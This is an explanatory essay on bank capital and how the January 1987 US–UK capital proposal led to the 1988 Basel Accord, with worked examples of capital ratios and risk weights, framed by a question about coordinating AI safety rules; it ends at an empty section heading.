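# The US–UK Agreement behind the 1988 Basel Capital Accord, and Whether Two States Could Set an AI Safety Standard the Same Way

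## Bank capital and the problem of regulating alone

The Basel Capital Accord is an international standard for how much of its own money, or capital, a bank must put behind its lending. Central bank governors from the main industrial countries endorsed it in July 1988. Until then, each country's bank supervisors had set their own capital rules or had set none. The Accord began as a joint proposal that the American federal bank supervisors and the Bank of England published in January 1987. Japan joined them later that year, and the rest of the Group of Ten industrial countries (eleven by then) followed. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the standard.

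Governments that want safety rules for the companies training the most capable AI models face a problem similar to the one bank regulators faced in the 1980s. Complying with rules takes a company time and money, some of its competitors answer to other governments, and no authority can legislate for all of them. The Basel Accord is a natural precedent because two states agreed on a technical standard that others then adopted. How far it applies to AI depends on what motivated the regulators in 1987, which is hard to understand without knowing what bank capital does and why a regulator hesitates to require more of it than regulators in other countries do.

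### What capital does

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, chiefly shareholders' money and retained profit, that can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The bank lends it out along with its deposits, so when regulators speak of banks "holding" capital, they don't mean cash kept in a vault. A bank must repay its depositors in full, but it owes its shareholders only what is left after its debts are paid.

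Take a bank with assets of 100, mostly loans. Depositors have supplied 95 of that and shareholders 5.

| | Assets | Owed to depositors | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| After a loss of 3 | 97 | 95 | 2 |
| After a loss of 7 | 93 | 95 | −2 |

After the loss of 3, the bank can still pay every depositor, though its shareholders have lost more than half their stake. After the loss of 7, it owes 95 and has 93. The shareholders lose everything but owe nothing more, because they have limited liability. The depositors, or whoever guaranteed the deposits (usually a public insurance fund), bear the remaining loss of 2. If the bank had started with capital of 8, it would have had 1 left after the same loss.

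Supervisors' idea of what this cushion is for changed over time. *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, cites an American official who said that supervisors at first cared about capital mainly as a way to pay everyone off when a bank closed. By the 1980s they also wanted it to cover unexpected losses while the bank kept operating, and to maintain the confidence of lenders who could withdraw their money at the first hint of trouble.

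### What a capital requirement costs

Shareholders take losses before depositors, so they expect a higher return. Suppose depositors accept 6% a year and shareholders want 16%. Two banks each make a loan of 100. Bank A's regulator requires 4 of capital against the loan, and Bank B's requires 8. Leaving aside wages, taxes and bad loans, the sums look like this.

| | Bank A (capital of 4) | Bank B (capital of 8) |
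|---|---|---|
| Interest to depositors | 96 × 6% = 5.76 | 92 × 6% = 5.52 |
| Return to shareholders | 4 × 16% = 0.64 | 8 × 16% = 1.28 |
| What the loan must earn | 6.40 | 6.80 |

Bank B must charge 6.80% where Bank A can charge 6.40%. In general, a loan must earn *d* + *k*(*e* − *d*), where *k* is the required share of capital, *d* is the deposit rate and *e* is the return shareholders expect. With these figures, each extra percentage point of required capital adds a tenth of a percentage point to the loan rate. On a $100 million loan the gap is $400,000 a year, enough for a large company with several banks bidding to notice. If Bank B matches Bank A's rate, then for every $100 it lends it has $0.88 left for shareholders after paying depositors, which is an 11% return on their $8 rather than the 16% they expect.

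This calculation exaggerates the gap because it holds both funding costs fixed as the bank gets safer. Lenders may charge a bank less if it has twice the capital, and a fall in Bank B's borrowing rate from 6% to about 5.57% would close the gap. Shareholders also bear less risk on each dollar, since the same loss is a smaller share of their larger stake, and the gap would also close if they accepted a return of 11%. The offset is usually incomplete, because depositors with a state guarantee have little reason to accept lower interest from a safer bank, and most tax systems let a bank deduct interest but not dividends.

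The calculation also assumes that shareholders everywhere want the same return. Steven Zimmer and Robert McCauley, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks' capital costs in the United States and five other industrial countries in *Bank cost of capital and international competition* (1990) and found differences. Because of such differences, a common capital requirement does not guarantee equal costs. If Bank B's home investors accepted a 10% return, it could hold 8 of capital and still charge only 6.32%, less than Bank A.

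### The regulator's dilemma

Suppose the two banks are in different countries and compete for the same borrowers. Bank B's regulator can keep its requirement at 8 and lose business to Bank A, or cut it to 4, which closes the price gap but halves the cushion against losses. If it cuts, both banks charge 6.40%, neither has an advantage, and a loss of 5 is enough to make either insolvent. Both regulators might well prefer that both require 8, but neither wants to be the only one to do so.

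The political scientist Ethan Kapstein named this choice between stability at home and competitiveness abroad the regulator's dilemma. In *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, Kapstein (1989) argued that states had often loosened their rules to give their banks a cost advantage, which he called competitive deregulation. He compared two banks, each with $100 of assets, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If shareholders demand a 50% return, the first bank must earn $2.50 for them and the second only $1.25. This slightly overstates the second bank's advantage, because it has to borrow the other $2.50 and pay interest on it, but at 6% the interest is only 15 cents.

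How much the dilemma affects a regulator depends on what the regulator cares about. One that worries about the deposit insurer's bill and very little about market share will stay at 8 whatever its neighbours do. A country can also adopt strict rules alone. Switzerland wrote minimum capital ratios into law in the 1930s, about half a century before the United States did. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) reports that Swiss banks were mostly indifferent to the rules until the rules began to limit their growth towards the end of the 1950s.

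By the 1970s banks had far more foreign competitors than before. American banks had 131 branches abroad in 1960 and nearly 800 in 1980, by GAO's count, while foreign banks' branches and agencies in the United States grew from 76 in 1972 to 442 in 1984. GAO described supervisors' fear of a "competition in laxity", in which banks open offices where supervision is weakest and their home supervisors relax their rules in response. A bank failure in a lax country could also harm banks in a strict one, because banks had lent one another more than $900 billion on the international market by the end of 1981.

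The Bank of England faced a small version of this dilemma in the mid-1980s, when banks were selling companies a promise to buy their short-term notes if investors would not. The Bank proposed that British banks count such promises when calculating how much capital they needed. Its governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, assured British bankers that the Bank was doing all it could to get consistent treatment from supervisors abroad. According to Euromoney's *An Idea Beaten by Reality*, the Japanese then proposed a lower capital requirement than the British one, and German banks asked for one lower still.

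Bank of England researchers later produced better measurements by studying changes in British capital requirements between 1998 and 2007. CLMR's *Bank of England Encourages Cross-country Co-operation on Macro-prudential Policies*, a note from a research centre in Sydney, summarises their results. Higher requirements substantially cut the growth of lending by the banks that had to meet them, but banks outside British regulation lent more and made up part of the difference. A country that tightens alone therefore loses some business to banks it doesn't regulate but still gets some of the restraint it wanted. The data begin a decade after the Accord, so they don't show how strong this effect was in the 1980s.

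### Two ways to measure

If regulators could agree on one requirement, nobody would gain by undercutting it. But they would first have to agree on what to measure, and in the 1980s they disagreed about that.

A capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its assets. The simple version counts every asset equally, so a bank with 5 of capital and 100 of assets has a ratio of 5%. A risk-weighted ratio counts each asset at a percentage of its value, called its risk weight, from 0 for the safest assets to 100 for ordinary loans. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a committee advising the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, used three weights: 0 for claims on member governments, 20 for claims on banks and 100 for nearly everything else. Suppose this bank has 20 in member governments' bonds, 30 in loans to other banks and 50 in loans to companies. Its weighted assets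 are 0 + 6 + 50 = 56, so its risk-weighted ratio is 5 divided by 56, or 8.9%. A bank with the same 5 of capital and all 100 in company loans has a risk-weighted ratio of only 5%, although both banks have the same simple ratio.

A simple ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, which pushes a bank that is short of capital towards the risky loan because it pays more. Risk weights remove that incentive between classes of asset but not within each class, since a loan to a weak company carries the same 100 percent weight as a loan to a sound one. They also require officials to decide which borrowers are safe, and a low weight makes credit cheaper for the borrowers who receive that weight.

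Some of a bank's risks do not appear among its assets. If the bank guarantees a customer's debt of 10, its simple ratio stays at 5% because it has lent nothing, but it will have to pay if the customer defaults. Guarantees and undrawn credit lines are called off-balance-sheet items. Counting the guarantee as an ordinary loan would raise weighted assets to 66 and lower the weighted ratio from 8.9% to 7.6%. The head of the regulators' international committee observed that banks took on more of this business as regulators paid more attention to capital.

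Countries also disagreed about what counted as capital, the numerator of the ratio. Many banks issued subordinated debt, bonds whose holders are repaid only after depositors and other creditors. It protects depositors when a bank closes but does not absorb losses while the bank stays open. *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* (Goodhart, 2011) reports that in 1975 West Germany did not let banks count it as capital, while Denmark allowed up to 40% and Luxembourg up to 50%. Continental countries tended to use risk-weighted ratios, while the English-speaking countries had no formal ratio. Even published figures could mislead. British banks' average ratio jumped to 7.4% in 1969, and Amrein attributes most of the rise to banks disclosing previously hidden reserves.

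### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee was the obvious place to settle these differences. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten and Switzerland set it up at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt failed because of foreign currency losses. In the early 1980s its members came from twelve countries: Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Each country usually sent one official from its central bank and, if it had a separate supervisory agency, one from there. They met three or four times a year at the Bank for International Settlements, with a Bank of England official in the chair. Peter Cooke became chairman in 1977, and people often called the group the Cooke Committee.

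The Committee could not bind anyone. It adopted papers only when all members agreed and sent important ones to the governors for approval, and each country then decided for itself what to do. Some changes needed legislation or touched tax and accounting rules, over which bank supervisors usually had no say. Cooke wrote in 1981, in the Bank of England's *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory authorities*, that the Committee did not set out to harmonise national arrangements, though he hoped that supervisors would converge over time by learning from each other.

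The Committee's main achievement had been to divide responsibility for banks' foreign offices between home and host countries, and to persuade members to supervise each bank on its worldwide business. This stopped banks from escaping their home rules by booking loans through foreign subsidiaries, but it did not address competition from banks whose home rules were weaker.

The Committee had made less progress on capital. Ratios had been falling in several countries as banks expanded abroad on thin margins and inflation eroded their profits, and in June 1982 the Committee urged supervisors to prevent further declines. Members could not agree on a proper level, so each was to keep its major banks' ratios from falling below their existing level. In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, suggested a simple common ratio of 5%, but the governors rejected the idea.

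The members did accept a method of comparison. The Committee would calculate capital ratios for a sample of each country's banks under several definitions of capital, from shareholders' equity alone to broader ones that included subordinated debt, using both weighted and unweighted assets. The Federal Reserve's representative hoped that supervisors would narrow the differences voluntarily once they saw them. Several of his colleagues told GAO that legal, tax and historical differences made a common standard very difficult. When GAO reported in February 1986, the Committee still regarded such a standard as a longer-term goal.

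## The United States, 1982–1986: higher capital at home and the demand for equal rules abroad

In early 1986, the Basel Committee still treated a common capital standard as a distant goal, but American regulators had stronger reasons than their foreign counterparts to want one soon. A debt crisis had come close to ruining the largest American banks, and Congress had responded by making the regulators set minimum capital levels. The banks complained that their foreign rivals faced no similar requirements.

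### Loans larger than the banks' capital

On 12 August 1982 Mexico's finance minister told American officials that his country could not make a payment due four days later on its $80 billion of debt. He also told the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. According to *The LDC Debt Crisis*, a history by the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), Mexico and other less-developed countries (LDCs) had borrowed from banks in dollars through the 1970s, at interest rates that reset about every six months. When American interest rates rose sharply in the early 1980s, so did the borrowers' interest bills, while a recession cut the prices of their exports. By October 1983, 27 countries had rescheduled their bank debts or were negotiating to do so.

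The nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Brazil and Argentina alone, according to the political scientist Thomas Oatley in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. A loss of 71 cents on each dollar of these loans would have used up all the banks' capital. Among the dozen largest banks, loans to five Latin American debtors ranged from 83% to 263% of capital. At the top of that range, a loss of 38 cents on the dollar would have used up the bank's capital.

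American supervisors had seen the loans growing and had done little to stop them. The law barred a national bank from lending more than 10% of its capital and surplus to one borrower. But state companies and agencies owed much of the Latin American debt, and it was unclear whether a government and its companies counted as one borrower. In 1979 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, ruled that they could count separately if each could service its own debt and the loan served its own business. He left the banks to decide whether a borrower met those tests. The FDIC history concludes that almost all the biggest banks would have been breaking the law by the time of the crisis if he had ruled the other way.

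After Mexico stopped paying, American regulators did not make the banks set aside large reserves against the loans, though some European authorities did. L. William Seidman, who later chaired the FDIC, wrote that seven or eight of the ten largest banks in the United States might have been insolvent under such a rule. The regulators preferred to give the banks time to rebuild their capital while the debtors kept paying interest, but the debtors needed new money to pay it.

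### What Congress wanted for the IMF money

Much of the new money was to come from the IMF. It would lend to the debtor governments, which could then pay the banks, and the banks in return would reschedule old loans and make new ones. To do this, the IMF needed to increase its resources by 47%. Oatley puts the American share at $8.4 billion, which Congress had to approve.

Many members of Congress saw this as a rescue of the banks at public expense. In December 1982, with unemployment high, the chairman of the House Banking Committee spoke of an "international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers", which he did not expect to be popular. William Isaac, then the FDIC's chairman, rejected the charge in testimony the following April, arguing that the banks would have to go on lending as part of the solution (*Statement on the Regulation of Foreign Lending Activities of American Banks*, Isaac,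 1983). They did, but a bank that lends a debtor the money for its next interest payment also protects the value of its old loans. IMF credit protected those loans too, and it put public money at risk.

Congress could not easily refuse the money, because a deeper crisis in Latin America would have hurt American exporters. According to *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011), the solution was to approve it and regulate the banks more strictly. The Federal Reserve, the Comptroller and the FDIC tried to prevent legislation by proposing a joint plan. Banks would disclose their large foreign exposures, spread the fees they earned on rescheduled loans over the life of the loan, and hold special reserves against the worst debts. Examiners would put more pressure on banks that had lent too much to one country. Isaac supported the plan and admitted that supervisors had "failed to effectively caution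 American banks".

The plan promised tighter capital standards for the most exposed banks but set no minimum ratio. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, warned against excessive regulation and said higher capital charges would weaken American banks against foreign ones. The banks objected even to the regulators' modest plan. The vice chairman of Chase Manhattan, one of the largest lenders, called tighter controls on foreign lending "unwise, unnecessary and counterproductive". According to Blom, a court case unrelated to Latin America tipped Congress towards a capital requirement.

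The Comptroller had ordered the First National Bank of Bellaire, in Texas, to raise its equity from 5.28% of its assets to at least 7%. The bank sued, and a federal appeals court threw out that part of the order. Judge Garza (1983), in *First National Bank of Bellaire v. Comptroller of the Currency*, found no substantial evidence that the bank's capital was unsafe. Examiners had given the bank the highest mark for its loans, earnings and ability to meet withdrawals. The Comptroller's expert had projected shortfalls by assuming that the bank would grow 21% a year, although the examiner who knew the bank expected 10% to 15%. The expert also showed that similar banks held more capital, but Garza pointed out that every bank in the group might be safe, including those with the least capital.

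The court did not say 7% was the wrong number, and the Comptroller could still act against a bank whose capital was demonstrably unsafe. But a regulator who had to prove the danger separately for each bank could hardly enforce a general minimum, because any bank below it could go to court and argue that its own loans were sound.

### What the 1983 Act required

The International Lending Supervision Act became law on 30 November 1983 as part of a larger package on international economic recovery. The Act, reproduced with later amendments in the United States Code's *International Lending Supervision* (2016), gave regulators two kinds of duty.

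At home, each federal banking agency had to make banks "achieve and maintain adequate capital" by setting minimum levels. An agency could set the level for each bank at its discretion and could treat a shortfall as an unsafe practice in itself. It could also order the bank to follow a plan for reaching the minimum, and that order had the same force as a final enforcement order. This removed the obstacle the Bellaire ruling had created. The trade newspaper American Banker reports that Congress designed the power expressly to overrule that decision. The same appeals court later held that courts could not review an agency's decision to issue such an order.

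Congress asked for much less abroad. The agencies had to consult foreign supervisors, aiming for "effective and consistent supervisory policies and practices" on international lending. The Federal Reserve's chairman and the Treasury Secretary had to urge the other main banking countries to maintain and, "where appropriate", increase the capital of their international banks. The law set no target ratio or deadline, included no penalty for countries that declined, and did not call for identical standards.

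Oatley describes a tighter bargain, in which Congress answered the banks' complaints by making higher American requirements depend on the completion of an international agreement. The Act's capital provisions contain no such link. They required the agencies to set minimums whatever other countries did, and the agencies did so three years before the Basel Accord existed. Members of Congress may still have voted more readily for the domestic half because the international half was there, which is how Blom reads the politics. The difference matters for judging how much pressure American negotiators were under. Because the domestic rules were not conditional, failure to reach an agreement would not have weakened them, but it would have left American banks with a requirement that their competitors might not share.

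The Act's definition of a banking institution excluded foreign banks themselves, though regulators could choose to apply the Act to their branches in the United States. A branch is part of its parent and normally has no shareholders of its own, so the capital behind its loans is the parent's. An American regulator who wanted a Japanese bank to hold more capital therefore needed either the cooperation of the Japanese authorities or some power over the parent's business in America.

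### Minimum ratios at home

In April 1985 the three agencies set the same minimums for all the banks they supervised, whatever their size. A bank had to hold total capital of at least 6% of its assets and primary capital, the kind that can absorb losses while the bank stays open, of at least 5.5% of its assets. Charles Collier, an FDIC official, described the effects to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement on the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983* (Collier, 1986). He reported that the average primary capital ratio of the 25 largest banks had risen from 5.70% at the end of 1983 to 6.97% in March 1986, when the lowest ratio among them was 6.20%.

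Collier also gives the nine largest banks' exposure to Latin America over time, in billions of dollars and, in brackets, as a share of the banks' capital.

| | June 1982 | December 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the nine banks | 22.8 | 42.3 |
| Owed by Mexico | 13.6 (59.8%) | 13.8 (32.7%) |
| Owed by Brazil | 12.3 (54.2%) | 15.8 (37.4%) |
| Owed by Argentina | 5.6 (24.6%) | 6.2 (14.7%) |
| The three together | 31.5 (138.5%) | 35.9 (84.8%) |

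The banks became safer without reducing these loans. The three countries owed them $4.3 billion more at the end of 1985 than in June 1982, and the debt shrank relative to the banks' capital only because that capital grew by 86%. The Act was not the only cause of that growth. By December 1983, a month after it became law, the nine banks' capital had reached $31.5 billion, so nearly half of the increase came before regulators could have used their new powers. Investors and lenders had reasons of their own to want stronger banks after 1982, and bankers could expect legislation. Collier claimed only that the Act probably explained some of the rise in capital ratios at the 25 largest banks.

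The new special reserves had much less effect. By the end of 1985 regulators required them against loans to seven countries, which together owed American banks only $2.4 billion. Mexico, Brazil and Argentina were clearly not among the seven, since each owed the nine largest banks more than twice that amount. Regulators relied on higher capital and patience for the big debtors.

### Volcker in Basel

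Volcker had taken the international half of his instructions to Basel soon after the Act passed, presenting his plans to the Committee in March 1984. An insider quoted by Kapstein, and later by Blom, said they were "greeted with a yawn". The governors were no keener on the common 5% ratio he suggested that year.

Blom suggests that members' earlier work on capital had dampened their interest in the American plan. The Committee's method of comparing ratios, with six classes of capital and seven categories of asset, had let each country keep its own rules. Members of the European Community were also working on capital standards among themselves. European officials were under less pressure to act, because their banks had lent less to the developing world relative to their size and supervisors let the banks build up hidden reserves. The plan's simple ratio also suited countries such as West Germany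 poorly, because their supervisors already weighted assets by risk.

The Act told Volcker to encourage other countries, but he had nothing to offer them and no penalty to threaten if they ignored him. After 1983 Congress mostly stopped following the subject, which left the Federal Reserve free to choose its own approach but with little political backing.

### Counting guarantees

The American minimums were easier to satisfy than they looked because they ignored off-balance-sheet items, a growing part of the big banks' business. Since the early 1970s, large companies had been borrowing less from banks and selling short-term notes, called commercial paper, directly to investors. A bank that lost such a customer could still earn a fee by issuing a standby letter of credit, a promise to pay the investors if the company failed to. Like other guarantees, these letters required no capital under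 a simple ratio.

At the ten largest American banks, standby letters of credit grew from 7.6% of assets in 1981 to 11.6% in mid-1985. If a bank just met the 6% minimum capital ratio, counting guarantees of that size as loans would lower its ratio to 5.4%. The uniform minimums took effect only in April 1985, so they cannot explain most of this growth. But regulators were already pressing for more capital, and fees were attractive to banks whose best borrowers had found cheaper funding elsewhere.

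In January 1986 the American regulators proposed a second ratio, to be used alongside the simple one, that would weight assets by risk and include standby letters of credit and similar promises. The change moved American practice closer to that of the countries that had shown no interest in Volcker's simple ratio. Blom reports that the British system inspired the American one.

### The banks' case for equal rules

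The proposal would raise the cost of a business in which American banks competed directly with foreign ones. If regulators required 6% capital against a $100 million guarantee of a company's commercial paper, the bank would need $6 million. At the rates in the earlier example, shareholders expect 16% on that money while depositors would accept 6%, so the requirement would cost the bank an extra $600,000 a year. If it charged the company half a percent, its fee would be only $500,000. A foreign bank whose supervisor required no capital against guarantees could offer the same guarantee at that price and keep the fee. As with loans, the calculation overstates the gap if investors accept lower returns from a safer bank, but a company choosing between guarantors would notice even a much smaller one.

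Bankers had been making this argument about ordinary loans since the Act was under discussion. According to Oatley, they claimed that differences in capital rules contributed directly to their difficulties competing with foreign banks, above all Japanese ones. Japanese banks overtook American banks as the largest international lenders around 1985 and held roughly a third of the market by 1987. Their government had also helped them by letting them deduct part of their losses on bad foreign debts from their taxes.

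These figures do not show that capital rules were the reason. International lending statistics are in dollars, and the yen rose from about 240 to the dollar in early 1985 to about 160 at the end of 1986. Over that period, the value of a 24 billion yen loan rose from $100 million to $150 million without any new lending. Japan's trade surplus also gave its banks a great deal of money to lend abroad.

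American banks had damaged their own position too. In 1981 six of the eight largest had the top credit rating from Moody's, and a year later only J.P. Morgan did. A lower rating raises a bank's borrowing costs. It also makes the bank's guarantees less valuable, because investors who buy guaranteed debt are relying on the bank's credit. More capital was part of the remedy, so the requirement the banks resented could also help them compete.

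American rules were not stricter in every respect. American regulators had been more lenient than some European ones about reserves for Latin American debt, and in 1989 Congress found that some American banks' reserves were still significantly lower than those of banks in a number of foreign countries. The bankers who asked for equal rules did not propose to match the higher foreign reserves.

The complaint about capital was still valid as far as it went. A regulator could reply that the guarantees were risky and that banks should have been holding capital against them already, but that did not help an American bank that lost the business to a competitor with a more lenient supervisor. The public was no safer either if the same guarantee moved to a bank with less capital. By 1986 the Federal Reserve had a domestic proposal that banks would accept more easily if foreign banks faced it too,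 and Congress had instructed it to seek common ground abroad. The Basel Committee had shown little interest, so American officials began quiet talks with the Bank of England that year.

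## The US–UK agreement of January 1987

The Bank of England and the three American federal bank agencies took about three months to agree on a common way to measure bank capital. They announced the proposal on 8 January 1987 and gave banks until 16 April to comment. The joint paper, the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), takes up seven pages of the Bank's quarterly bulletin, including tables.

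### Why three months were enough

In the summer of 1986 American supervisors were revising their January proposal to add a risk-weighted capital ratio to the simple one. The Bank of England had used a risk-weighted ratio since 1980 and was extending it to more off-balance-sheet items. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Quarterly Review* (1988), the Americans saw this similarity as an opportunity, and in the autumn they put their own proposal aside to write a joint one with the Bank.

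Both sides had therefore done much of the design work before the talks began. The American agencies had been developing risk weights since the summer of 1985. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the notice that accompanied the joint paper, also credited two years of work in the Basel Committee. The Bank gave up its own weights of 150% and 200% for property, unquoted investments and loans to borrowers connected with the lending bank, and most of these assets would now count at 100%.

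Defining capital took more rethinking, because each country had its own definition. The negotiators settled some of the difficult cases by letting banks keep counting existing items that did not meet the new tests. American banks could still count certain bonds that convert into shares, and British banks could still count past increases in the value of their premises.

It also helped that only two countries had to agree, whereas the Basel Committee adopted a paper only when all its members agreed. New York and London were so important to international banking that supervisors in both countries thought a shared framework would be a major step towards a wider standard.

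### What the Bank of England wanted

The Bank gave three reasons in the notice. Banks with international business were increasingly asking for national rules to converge, the rapid growth of international banking had strengthened the case for common requirements on "both prudential and competitive grounds", and banks were trading new kinds of instrument in all the main financial centres. The Bank did not say whether safety or competition mattered more to it, but it probably cared about both, since it had already tried to count banks' promises to buy unsold notes while seeking consistent treatment abroad. The agreement with Washington gave it a partner willing to count such promises.

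The Bank may also have wanted a stronger bargaining position in Brussels, but this is an inference, since neither the notice nor the joint paper gives it as a reason. Members of the European Community were working on capital standards of their own, and Britain would have to apply whatever they adopted. A text already agreed with the United States would have strengthened the Bank's bargaining position, because other members would have had to consider the drawbacks of adopting rules that differed from those in New York and London. The only Community law in the joint paper is a directive on bank accounts, which let each member state decide whether its banks could keep some profits undisclosed. The Bank cited it as a reason to put off deciding whether the few British banks that did so should stop.

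Other evidence on this point is mixed. A Treasury minister told Parliament a week later that the agreement drew on discussions in Brussels as well as Basel. British officials therefore knew the Community's plans well, but the minister didn't describe the agreement as a response to them. The Bank said in its notice that it hoped other countries would follow, "notably Japan and the other countries represented in the G10". Five of those other countries were also in the Community, but the Bank named only Japan. The evidence therefore supports competition with Japanese banks as a motive more strongly than rivalry with Brussels, though the Bank could have had both in mind.

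The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the other American agencies listed their goals in a joint press release (OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve, 1987). They wanted capital requirements to reflect differences in risk, to cover some off-balance-sheet items and to stop penalising banks for holding safe, liquid assets. Bringing American policy closer to that of other countries came last on the list. The joint paper's "principal objective", by contrast, is convergence among countries with major banking centres. The Americans were still trying to repair a simple ratio that the Bank had never relied on, and an international agreement helped them do it.

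### What counted as capital

The supervisors' main test for primary capital was whether it could absorb losses while the bank kept operating. Ordinary shares and retained profits clearly passed this test, so a bank could count them without limit. It could also count outside shareholders' stakes in its subsidiaries and, for the time being, general reserves against losses it had not yet identified.

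If a bank sets aside $10 million for a loan it knows will fail, that money cannot absorb any other loss, so both authorities excluded such provisions from capital. But the supervisors worried that a bank might call a reserve general when it expected to use it for one group of loans, such as those to Latin America, and they could not always tell. They let banks count all general reserves for the time being and asked for comments on whether to phase them out of capital.

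The supervisors limited the amount that a bank could count of some weaker items:

- preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend ahead of ordinary shares, if they had no repayment date or an original life of at least 25 years;
- debt with no repayment date, if it ranked behind other creditors, could absorb losses at any time and let the bank defer interest when it made no profit;
- debt that could only turn into other primary capital, on the same conditions.

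Together these could not exceed half of what remained after subtracting intangible assets from the unlimited items. Intangible assets include goodwill, the amount a bank pays for another business above the value of what it can identify and sell. In the paper's example, a bank has $100 million of unlimited items and $10 million of intangibles, so it can count up to $45 million of limited items, half of the remaining $90 million. The bank also has to deduct the intangibles from its total, so its capital is at most 100 + 45 − 10 = $135 million, of which the limited items make up a third.

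The New York Fed's article misstates this limit. It says that a bank could count limited items up to the full amount of its unlimited capital, which would allow $90 million or $100 million in the example, about half of the total. The Basel Committee's paper of December 1987 did allow its second class of capital to equal its first. The article was written after that paper, so the error may come from applying the December limit to the January agreement.

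Primary capital excluded subordinated debt with a fixed repayment date. It also excluded increases in the market value of long-term investments that a bank still carried at their old price, a rule that was unfavorable to Japanese banks. Supervisors would consider such items separately when judging a bank's total capital.

Besides intangibles, a bank had to deduct from its capital any investments in subsidiaries whose accounts it did not combine with its own. The Bank of England also deducted holdings of other banks' capital, with some exceptions for dealers. Without this deduction, if Bank A bought $10 million of new shares from Bank B, and Bank B spent the money on new shares in Bank A, both would report $10 million more capital although no outside investor had added anything. The Americans accepted the principle of deducting these holdings but would decide case by case.

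### Weights, exceptions and a dissent

The supervisors used five risk weights because they judged that more would add complexity and paperwork with no assurance of a better result. The two countries shared most of the weights, but each kept some exceptions for its own institutions.

| Weight | Both countries | Britain only | United States only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; claims on the home central bank | Government-guaranteed export and shipbuilding loans | |
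| 10% | Home government securities with a year or less to run | Short-term loans to certain money-market firms and dealers in government bonds | |
| 25% | Longer home government securities; loans to banks with a year or less to run; loans secured by cash or home government debt | Loans to local authorities | |
| 50% | Claims on development institutions of which the home government is a member | | Claims on government-sponsored agencies; general debts of states and local governments |
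| 100% | Loans to companies; longer loans to banks; most loans to foreign governments; all other assets | Net foreign currency position | Local governments' bonds that finance particular projects |

Many of the exceptions made little difference to competition. A British bank lending to a British council needed half as much capital as an American bank lending to an American city, but the two did not often bid for the same loan. The exception for exports could matter more, because exporters from the two countries competed for customers. British banks needed no capital for export loans that their government guaranteed, while American banks had to count comparable loans at 25%.

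The weights did not reflect the risk that a whole country would run short of foreign currency. Dollar loans to the governments of Mexico and France both carried a 100% weight, the same as a loan to a sound company. The agreement left this risk to bank examiners, although Mexico had stopped paying more than four years earlier.

The 10% and 25% weights on American and British government bonds covered the risk that rising interest rates would lower the bonds' value, since nobody expected either government to default. If market rates rise to 8%, a ten-year bond paying 6% loses value because new bonds pay more. A longer bond loses more than a shorter one, so until they could find a better measure, the supervisors gave the higher weight to securities with over a year to run.

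Two of the three American agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, disagreed, and a footnote records their dissent. They argued that a supervisor cannot tell from a single asset how exposed a bank is to interest rates. A bank that funds a five-year bond with a five-year fixed-rate deposit loses little when rates rise, because its cost of funding stays the same. They wanted examiners to judge this risk bank by bank and proposed a 10% weight for all Treasury securities. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England accepted the reasoning but kept the split as a reasonable interim step, and the agreement went ahead despite the dissent.

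### Promises that had not yet become loans

For off-balance-sheet items, a bank first multiplied the amount it had promised by a conversion factor to get an equivalent loan amount, then applied the weight for the customer. A guarantee of a company's debt converted at 100%, because the bank bears the full risk from the day it signs. A commercial letter of credit, which supports a trade payment, converted at 50%, so one for $10 million counted as $5 million. The supervisors' reasons for the lower figure included the customer's strong incentive to pay if it wanted to stay in business and the banks' claim that losses on these credits were low.

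For undrawn credit lines and similar commitments, the factor was 10% for terms of a year or less, 25% for terms of more than one year and up to five, and 50% for longer terms. The supervisors worried most about long-term promises to lend when other lenders would not, such as the note-buying promises that the Bank had acted on alone in the mid-1980s.

The regulators measured a commitment's length up to the earliest date on which the bank could cancel it unconditionally. A seven-year credit line of $100 million counted as $50 million, but only $10 million if the bank could cancel it every year. A bank could therefore cut the capital it needed for such a line by four-fifths by adding a yearly right to cancel. Customers might not accept this, since a credit line the bank can withdraw every year is much less useful in a crisis.

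### One bank's ratio

Suppose a bank has assets of 100. Off its balance sheet, it has also guaranteed 10 of company debt and promised companies another 20 of credit for three years.

| Item | Amount | Conversion factor | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government securities, a year or less to run | 20 | | 10% | 2.0 |
| Home government securities, over a year to run | 20 | | 25% | 5.0 |
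| Loans to other banks, a year or less to run | 10 | | 25% | 2.5 |
| Loans to companies | 50 | | 100% | 50.0 |
| Guarantees of company debt | 10 | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Three-year commitments to companies | 20 | 25% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Total | | | | 74.5 |

If the bank has primary capital of 6 after deductions, its ratio is 6 divided by 74.5, or about 8.1%. Its simple ratio is 6%. The 6 could consist of 4 in ordinary shares and retained profits and 2 in limited items, but not 3 of each, since 3 in ordinary shares and retained profits would allow only 1.5 in limited items.

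The guarantees and commitments, the new business that worried supervisors, lower the ratio from 10.1% to 8.1%. Under the old American rule they had no effect on it. To guarantee another 10 of company debt and keep its ratio at 8.1%, the bank would need about 0.8 more capital. The OCC and FDIC's preferred weight on government securities would have reduced weighted assets to 71.5 and raised the ratio to 8.4%.

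The bank could also improve its weighted ratio without raising any capital. If it put the money from 10 of repaid company loans into short-term government securities, its weighted assets would fall to 65.5 and its weighted ratio would rise to 9.2%, while its simple ratio would stay the same.

### The missing minimum

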